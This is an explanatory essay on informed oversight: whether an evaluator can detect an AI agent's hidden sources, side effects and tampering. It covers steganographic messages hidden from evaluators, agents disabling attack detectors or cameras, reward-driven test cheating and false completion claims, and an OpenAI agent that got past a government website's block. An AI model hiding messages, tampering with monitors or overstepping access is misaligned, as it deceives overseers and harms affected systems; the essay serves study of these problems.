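4. It merges overlapping results and uses BM25 to rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the prompt and the response.

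The tool is fast because it prepares an alphabetical index of the training data. The index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In principle, it can find a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions in about 42 comparisons, because each comparison halves the number of positions left to search. The tool took 4.5 seconds on average to process a response of about 450 tokens.

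This partly solves the problem of the missing pointer, because the evaluator does not have to suspect a particular document in advance. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When a model correctly solved a competition problem, the tool traced one calculation (that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten) to a set of training examples. Neither match proves much, because the phrase is famous and the calculation could appear in any textbook on probability. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output or as a citation for it.

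*Influence functions* estimate how much each training example affected a particular output, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts the weights during training. Liu and colleagues consider this method impractical for trillions of tokens because of the computing it would take. They matched words instead, assuming that training examples with the same wording as the output are likely to have influenced it.

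The tool also needs the full training data. Most leading developers keep theirs secret, so only they can run the tool on their models. In the enzyme dispute, for example, an independent search for Mestre's drafts would require Anthropic's cooperation, and it would find them only if Claude had repeated some of their wording.

Rewording quickly defeats the search. Suppose a disguised copy replaces one word in five at random. A given run of ten words then has about an 11% chance of staying intact, and a run of 40 words has about a 1 in 7,500 chance. Most of the runs that remain are only a few words long, and many unrelated documents will contain the same ones.

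The same thing happens with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test on copied code with changed names, such as a variable renamed from "total" to "sum". OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match, and the true source no longer came first in the results. The test gave full marks when the true source came first, half when it came second, and so on, and on the longer pieces OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method. With word-for-word copying, by contrast, longer passages are easier to trace.

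A borrowed idea may share no wording with its source. The developer could use embeddings to search by meaning instead, but she would then get far more chance matches. If one document in a million looked suspicious, an essay that borrowed nothing would still match about 3,200 of the 3.2 billion documents that OLMo was trained on. A record of what the agent had read would not shorten that list, because the agent was trained on all of them.

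### Reading the agent's computation

Everything an agent uses while it writes, whether it came from a book or from training, has to pass through the network's internal values. A developer can record all of those values, but she cannot read them because they are long lists of numbers with no labels. She could train a second model to translate them into a description of the essay's sources for the evaluator.

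Christiano considered this idea and objected that the agent's internal representations serve its task, not a reader. Training keeps whatever representations help the agent earn its reward, whether or not another model can interpret them. People's private notes have the same problem. A student who scribbles "p. 40, the ghost bit" knows what it means, but a much better scholar may have no idea which book it refers to. The agent's later layers can use its representations because they developed alongside the layers that produce them. A second model has to work out what the representations mean from outside, and further training of the agent may change them.

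The second model would also need its own reward. The developer can check its reports only when she already knows the source, so she would have to train it on cases with planted sources and hope that it works equally well on other cases. If she rewarded it for reports that the evaluator found convincing, it would have the same incentive to mislead her that the agent has.

Simpler readings are sometimes possible. Van Dort and Heuss traced much of a small model's decision to cite a document to a matching word, but that was one narrow decision. OpenAI lists monitoring internal values among the alternatives it is investigating as written reasoning becomes less informative, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests it for cases where a model does not acknowledge a hint anywhere.

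### What would it mean to know everything the agent knows?

Logs, written reasoning and readings of the network's internals are all meant to help the evaluator know everything the agent knows. The mathematical argument for letting a capable evaluator score a weaker agent assumes that the evaluator has this knowledge. But that assumption is hard to define precisely, because a neural network does not come with a list of what it knows.

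In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define the standard, which he called *ascription universality*. "Ascription" means attributing beliefs to something. One can simply ask the evaluator, who may be a person or a whole question-answering system, what she believes and take her answer. For an arbitrary computer program, Christiano allows any reasonable method of inferring its beliefs from its behavior.

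His simplest example is a program that returns 1 when given the number 113327. Suppose it would have returned 0 if the number had been composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). One can then say the program "knows" that 113327 is prime, even if nothing inside it resembles a statement about primes.

Suppose somebody asks the evaluator whether 113327 is prime. If she knows only that about one number in twelve of that size is prime, she will put the probability at about 9%. An onlooker who sees both her answer and the program's will trust the program's, which shows that it contains information hers lacks. If she instead divides the number by every prime up to 331, finds no divisor and answers that it is prime, the onlooker has nothing more to learn from the program.

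Christiano turns this comparison into a condition called *dominance*. Let E₁ stand for the evaluator's expectations, E₂ for the program's and E for the onlooker's. The evaluator dominates the program if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. In the example, X is 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is not, and Φ might be "the evaluator says 9% and the program says 100%". The equation requires the onlooker to go on trusting the evaluator's figure after learning this. For the plagiarised essay, X is 1 if the essay is a copy. An evaluator who puts the chance at 10% does not dominate an agent that knows it copied, because anyone who learned both would believe the agent.

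No single evaluator could dominate every program, since there is always a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore lets the evaluator's resources grow with the program it has to judge. A method of building evaluators is ascription universal if, for every program, it produces an evaluator that dominates that program. He hopes for an evaluator only slightly more powerful than the program. The evaluator might be a debate between AI systems, with more rounds for a more complex program.

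The standard is demanding because it also covers knowledge that nobody put into words. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a curve that appears in pictures of dogs. If the curve has proved reliable in training, the evaluator has to understand what it implies about a new picture and can't dismiss it as a trick of the network. But she doesn't have to follow every step of the computation, as long as she ends up knowing whatever the network can be said to know.

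Christiano himself raised several doubts about the definition, the biggest being that he could not say precisely which ways of attributing beliefs to a program are reasonable. For example, 113327 is prime as a matter of logic, so it is unclear what it means to ask how the program would have behaved if the number had been composite, and he was not sure that anyone could make the question precise. If a program simulates a room with two people in it atom by atom, one might even attribute to the program every belief about them that follows from the simulation. The evaluator would then have to work out what the people are doing from the positions of the atoms.

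Christiano also disliked the role of the onlooker. Dominance depends on whom the onlooker trusts, so a method can meet the standard from the point of view of the engineers who built it and fail from that of a user who knows something they don't. A guarantee about what the onlooker expects is also weaker than one about what is true. Christiano thought the weaker guarantee might be enough for his purposes, because the fear that an agent will trick its evaluator is also an expectation. He presented the definition as preliminary and gave it an awkward name, partly to save a better name for a better definition.

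The definition gives an odd result for a source absorbed in training. An agent that reproduces a book from its weights would have written something else if the book had been different, so by the reasoning about the prime number it knows what the book says. It may still not know that the words came from a book. An evaluator who knew exactly what the agent knows would then be no better able to recognise the copy. Christiano's practical versions partly deal with this by counting the training process as part of the program. The evaluator can then consult individual documents in the training data, and in some versions the AI systems that assist her train together with the agent, which might help them learn its internal notation. He thought none of these versions would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism. Whether any method can meet the standard is still an open theoretical problem.

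## Does the example carry over to hidden side effects?

The evaluator may want to know not only where an essay came from but also what else the agent did while producing it. A *side effect* is a consequence of the agent's actions that is not part of the result the user asked for. For example, an agent asked to make a company's website load faster might delete the backup copies of the customer database to free up the server. The pages then load in half the time, and the evaluator, who measures the loading time, gives a high score. She would see the problem in seconds if she opened the backup folder, but nothing on the website gives her a reason to.

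The website goes wrong in the same way as the plagiarised essay. The output looks right, but its value depends on something outside it: an earlier text for the essay, and the missing backups for the website. The agent itself opened the book or deleted the files, but the evaluator doesn't know where to look. An evaluator who bases the score only on the task and the output will therefore reward the deletion just as they would reward the copying.

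Taylor and colleagues treat plagiarism as one instance of a general pattern, in which a system departs from the intended behaviour in a way that is hard to detect. Their agenda opens with a team that wants an AI system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan is to rent computing power to search possible remedies. Another is to build large numbers of robotic laboratories, which would run experiments very quickly but badly damage the biosphere. An evaluator who considered only how soon each plan would find a cure might prefer the laboratories.

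### Messages in pictures of cats

Taylor and colleagues also use the earlier example of cat pictures that might contain hidden messages. A digital picture typically stores the brightness of each colour at each point as a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits. Changing the lowest-order bit alters the brightness by one step, which nobody can see. An honest agent in this example would fill these bits at random, but a dishonest one could use them to hide a message instead. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points in three colours has three million of these bits, enough for about 60,000 words.

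The agent encrypts its message with the recipient's public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with that key, but only the recipient has the private key needed to decrypt it. To everyone else, a well-encrypted message looks like random noise, so the evaluator can't tell a picture with a hidden message from one without, even if she is more intelligent than the agent. Her better judgement was useful for the essay once she had the source, but here it would have to be good enough to break the encryption.

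The agent could prove its guilt by giving her the message and any random numbers it used in the encryption. She could then encrypt the message again with the public key and compare the result with the bits in the picture. As with the string z in Christiano's toy model, only the agent can supply this proof.

Unlike with the essay, the evaluator can destroy any message in the picture's lowest-order bits, even one she doesn't suspect, by overwriting those bits with random ones before anyone else receives the picture. But the agent can hide information elsewhere. If it chooses among 1,024 equally good pictures, its choice can convey ten bits, so a hundred such pictures could carry about twenty words. Taylor and colleagues consider the hidden-message example less plausible than plagiarism, but use it because it makes the difficulty especially clear.

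### An agent that defends a computer

Christiano's later example, in which an agent defends a computer system against attackers, has higher stakes. He explained how training could go wrong:

1. The user gives the agent a high reward when it looks as if nobody has attacked successfully.
2. The agent searches for actions that will lead the user to that conclusion.
3. Undermining the tools that detect attacks is one such action, so the agent does that instead of protecting the computer.

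Suppose attackers strike in one week out of ten, an honest defence stops four fifths of the attacks, and the detector registers every break-in. An honest agent then has a quiet week 98% of the time. An agent that only disables the detector has a quiet week every time, so it scores higher, even though attackers break in during 10% of weeks instead of 2%.

Watching what the agent does may not be enough to prevent this. The evaluator could see every bit the agent sends over a network and still learn almost nothing, because a sequence that looks harmless can badly damage the machine that receives it. Christiano argues that an evaluator can miss an attack by failing to understand an action just as well as by failing to observe it. A log of the books the agent opened helps her detect plagiarism because she can read the books, but a log of network traffic helps only if she can work out what the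 traffic does.

Unlike the plagiarist, the agent in this example also tampers with the evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made tampering the central case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would alter the cameras to show happy people whatever was really happening.

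The evaluator of the essay has genuine evidence but too little of it, so she can learn more by checking more books. But a second camera adds no useful evidence if the agent has altered that one too. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about a system that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room but instead fools a camera, a set of scales and a human observer. They doubt that adding more sensors would keep working against highly capable systems.

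### Can the evaluator reject what she doesn't understand?

In a long online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, first asked Christiano why it mattered whether an AI system could create original art. Christiano referred him to the computer-security example, which answers the question adequately because intruders in a computer system can do serious harm. Dai still did not see a problem, since the evaluator could give a low score to any proposal she couldn't understand.

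Dai accepted that this would limit the agent to the evaluator's level. He thought the limit was tolerable because in Christiano's wider plan, *iterated amplification*, a person supervises each new agent with the help of earlier ones, so the evaluator becomes more capable over time.

Christiano replied that the rule would make agents less capable, because they could not use actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. He thinks intelligent human behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. Improving the evaluator might not help, because by the time she understood one such action, a more capable agent would have found others that she didn't. Developers who ignored the rule would have better agents than those who followed it. This is a good reason to expect developers to abandon the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is unsafe. Dai noticed this gap and said the post he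 had read never mentioned competitiveness. Christiano thought they had been mixing up several proposals.

His other reply is more damaging to the rule. Any action has many consequences that the evaluator understands and many that she doesn't, so it is unclear what it would mean to accept only the actions she understands. The plagiarised essay supports him, because she understands every sentence of it and so has no reason under the rule to mark it down. The cat pictures support him too, since even the honest ones contain random bits that she can't interpret.

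Dai then suggested that the evaluator ask herself how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it. She would sometimes approve of something harmful, but she would make the same mistake if she made the decisions herself. Christiano disagreed, saying that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they found them by luck or by a very powerful search.

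Dai answered with the example of a person who has an imperfect detector of network attacks. She tries various ways of protecting her network, and one of them happens to make the detector miss an attack. She concludes that it works and does more of it. This is a fair counterexample, and it shows that the problem can arise without any AI system. Training makes the problem worse because it tries many more options. If one measure in 100,000 has this effect, a person who tries 50 measures has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one. A training run with a million attempts would find about ten, and the reward would make them more common.

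Dai also asked why the agent couldn't explain its action. Christiano gave two difficulties. First, the evaluator sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which might require a rival AI, as in debate. Second, an agent may know things because of complicated patterns in its training data that no brief explanation would convey. The second difficulty applies much more to the defended computer than to a plagiarised essay, which can be explained by naming one book.

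Dai wondered whether the evaluator could study the same training data. Christiano thought this was a reason to believe the problem might be solvable, but he saw no guarantee that the evaluator would learn everything the agent had. His answer seems right, because a person who had all of a language model's training data would still struggle to work out what the model had learned from it.

### Does the agent need hidden goals?

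Many fears about AI concern an agent that has its own goals and behaves well only while that serves them. Christiano and Dai discuss this in terms of *inner optimisers*. These are systems, produced by training, that search for ways to achieve a goal that may differ from the one the developer intended. Dai asked whether informed oversight was just another name for catching such agents. The art example had seemed to him to be about something else.

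Christiano said that the two problems are connected but not the same. To set the right rewards, a developer needs to find out what the agent knows about a proposed action, even if the agent pursues only reward. She also needs to find this out when she tests for hidden goals, because she has to recognise unacceptable behaviour when a test provokes it. If she trained the agent to imitate good examples instead of training it on a score, she would need to find this out only for the tests.

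The plagiarism example supports this separation, since the agent copies only because copying scores well. Another participant described a more sinister agent, which searches for plans that serve a malicious goal and look good to the evaluator, then submits the best one with an ordinary explanation. Dai objected that a similar agent would score higher if it cared slightly less about the malicious goal and slightly more about looking good, so further training should remove the malicious goal. The other participant agreed in theory, but said that reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best-scoring agent.

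Even if Dai is right about this, training would produce an agent whose only goal is to look good, much like the plagiarist. Dai also expected that too much of such training would expose flaws in the evaluator's judgement. His argument gives some reason to worry less about hidden goals, but not about hidden sources or side effects.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the task as part of an internal evaluation of what the agent could do. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise in some places and an evaluation in others. The difference matters because a high score would have made the agent more likely to behave the same way again only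 if the task was part of training.

The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the site exists to let anyone download such data anonymously. When the site blocked the agent's request for some information, the agent found a way around the restriction. TechRadar notes that nobody has made the technical details public.

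The two sides disagree about what the agent did next. OpenAI says it saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, says it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown reports that investigators were still examining that claim in late September and that OpenAI did not confirm it in its published account. Both sides say they have no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. TechRadar mentions three other government bodies that the agent might have affected, but officials told BOL News that its access to the other sites was authorised and involved only public information.

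OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while investigating what TechRadar quotes as "misaligned model activity". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected it, and that Albanese said the investigation would look into why. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the intrusion, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws.

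A figure for health spending looks the same whether the agent took it from a public table or a restricted file, so a grader who checked only for accuracy would have had no reason to mark the answer down. The agent may have used the restricted files in its answer. If so, it had a hidden source as well as a side effect, and both would have been visible in a record of the files it opened.

But OpenAI has not published the answer or its score, so the case doesn't show that the agent gained anything by breaking in. It also doesn't show that the agent tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI, quoted by Cyprus Mail, said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The case is still good evidence that an intrusion can go unnoticed for weeks by both the developer whose agent committed it and the site's owner.

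### Where the comparison weakens

An evaluator checking an essay for plagiarism knows that if it was copied, the source is a text, probably one in the library. She can draw 100 books at random, as Saunders proposed, and calculate her chance of finding the right one. But nobody has a list of everything an action might affect, so an evaluator checking for side effects cannot sample from one or say what fraction she has checked. In the website example, she might inspect the payment system, the server's security and the customers' passwords, but never think of the backups.

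A suspected side effect can also be harder to confirm than a suspected copy. She can confirm a copy by reading two texts side by side, but to confirm a side effect she has to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had acted differently. Months after the Medicare intrusion, investigators were still trying to establish whether the agent had written any files. Damage to the biosphere from thousands of laboratories could take years to measure, and people might still disagree about its cause.

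She then has to decide which effects matter. Renting computers for a month uses electricity and may raise the price for other customers, but few people would reject a cure for Parkinson's disease for those reasons. Taylor and colleagues list rewarding a system for reaching its goal with as few side effects as possible as an open research topic. With a general penalty for changing things, the evaluator would not need to know in advance which change to look for, so the penalty might partly replace a pointer. But it would also discourage useful changes, including some the user wanted.

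Side effects are sometimes easier to prevent than plagiarism. A developer can make the backups impossible to delete, but locking the library to prevent plagiarism would defeat the purpose of the essay. The Medicare task, however, required the agent to look for information on other people's websites. OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by cutting the agent off from the internet, but then it could not have done most of the research.

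Some side effects are also discovered without anybody searching for them. The company will learn about its backups when a disk fails, and the victim of a break-in may notice and complain, but an author whose book an agent has copied may never see the essay. A developer could therefore delay rewards until problems have had time to appear. That would work for a website that crashes within an hour, but few developers would wait 54 days to score each attempt. If she penalised only the side effects that had appeared by the time she scored an attempt, training would favour actions whose harm takes longer to show.

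However, the evaluator needs to know only about the consequences that the agent knows about, which makes the open-ended search more manageable. Arbital's condition is that the agent should be unable to predict whether her score will be too high or too low. If neither of them foresees that an action will damage something, the score will be too high, but the agent has no reason to choose the action because of her mistake.

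A comment in the discussion with Christiano describes a case in which even that would not be enough. An agent might follow a line of thought that has nothing to do with fooling the evaluator but happens to trigger a flaw in her judgement. It thinks this way only because such thoughts earned high rewards in training. Nothing the agent knows would reveal the trick, because it doesn't know that there is one. In reply, somebody suggested inspecting successive versions of the agent from training, finding where the problem began to develop, and retraining from just before that point, but admitted that recognising such a problem was the hard part and still an open question.

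### Safety research written by AI

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to AI safety research. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research, and each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that these agents' assessments could still be convincing and badly wrong.

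One reason they give is what they call optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback pushes agents towards research that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers reject 90% of papers with an obvious error but only 10% of papers with a subtle one. If training then makes the next hundred papers resemble the approved ones, a larger share of their errors will be subtle.

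| | First 100 papers | Next 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 75 |
| Obvious error | 20 | 2.5 |
| Subtle error | 20 | 22.5 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 20 | 4.5 |

The number of flawed papers falls only from 40 to 25, but rejections fall by more than three quarters, so the research appears to have improved much more than it has. Nine tenths of the flawed papers now contain a subtle error. The example supports the claim that training concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. It doesn't show that training makes research worse overall, since there are more sound papers than before. For training to make research worse overall, subtle errors would have to be easier to produce than sound research, just as copying is easier than writing something new.

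Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of current models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models can produce misleading work when they cannot do what the user wants. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so the figures are weak evidence about errors that get past reviewers.

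The argument comes closest to the plagiarism example when an error is easy to recognise but hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model being tested could learn that it is taking a test. A reviewer would understand the flaw as soon as somebody pointed to the file name, but in a project with thousands of files she may never look at it.

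The example carries over less well to other errors. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much that evidence reveals about behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Showing a reviewer the original novel settles whether the agent copied, but there is no equivalent source that would settle this kind of question. The agent may also believe its own mistaken conclusion, so a reviewer who knew everything the agent knew might still approve the paper.

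An assessment can go wrong even when every paper in it is correct. Suppose the odds that a new agent is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%. A reviewer could not discover this shared reliance by checking the papers one at a time, so here too the problem lies outside each output she looks at. But the theory need not be hidden, since every paper might state it openly.

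In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. The field gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot depend on such correction, because researchers might discover a mistaken assessment only after a developer had released a dangerous system.

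They suggest measuring the problem with planted errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with an AI system's help. The researchers could then count the errors the second team missed, as in the experiments with planted hints. But the agent could plant only errors it recognised as errors, so the exercise would reveal less about mistakes that training had favoured without anyone, including the agent, noticing.
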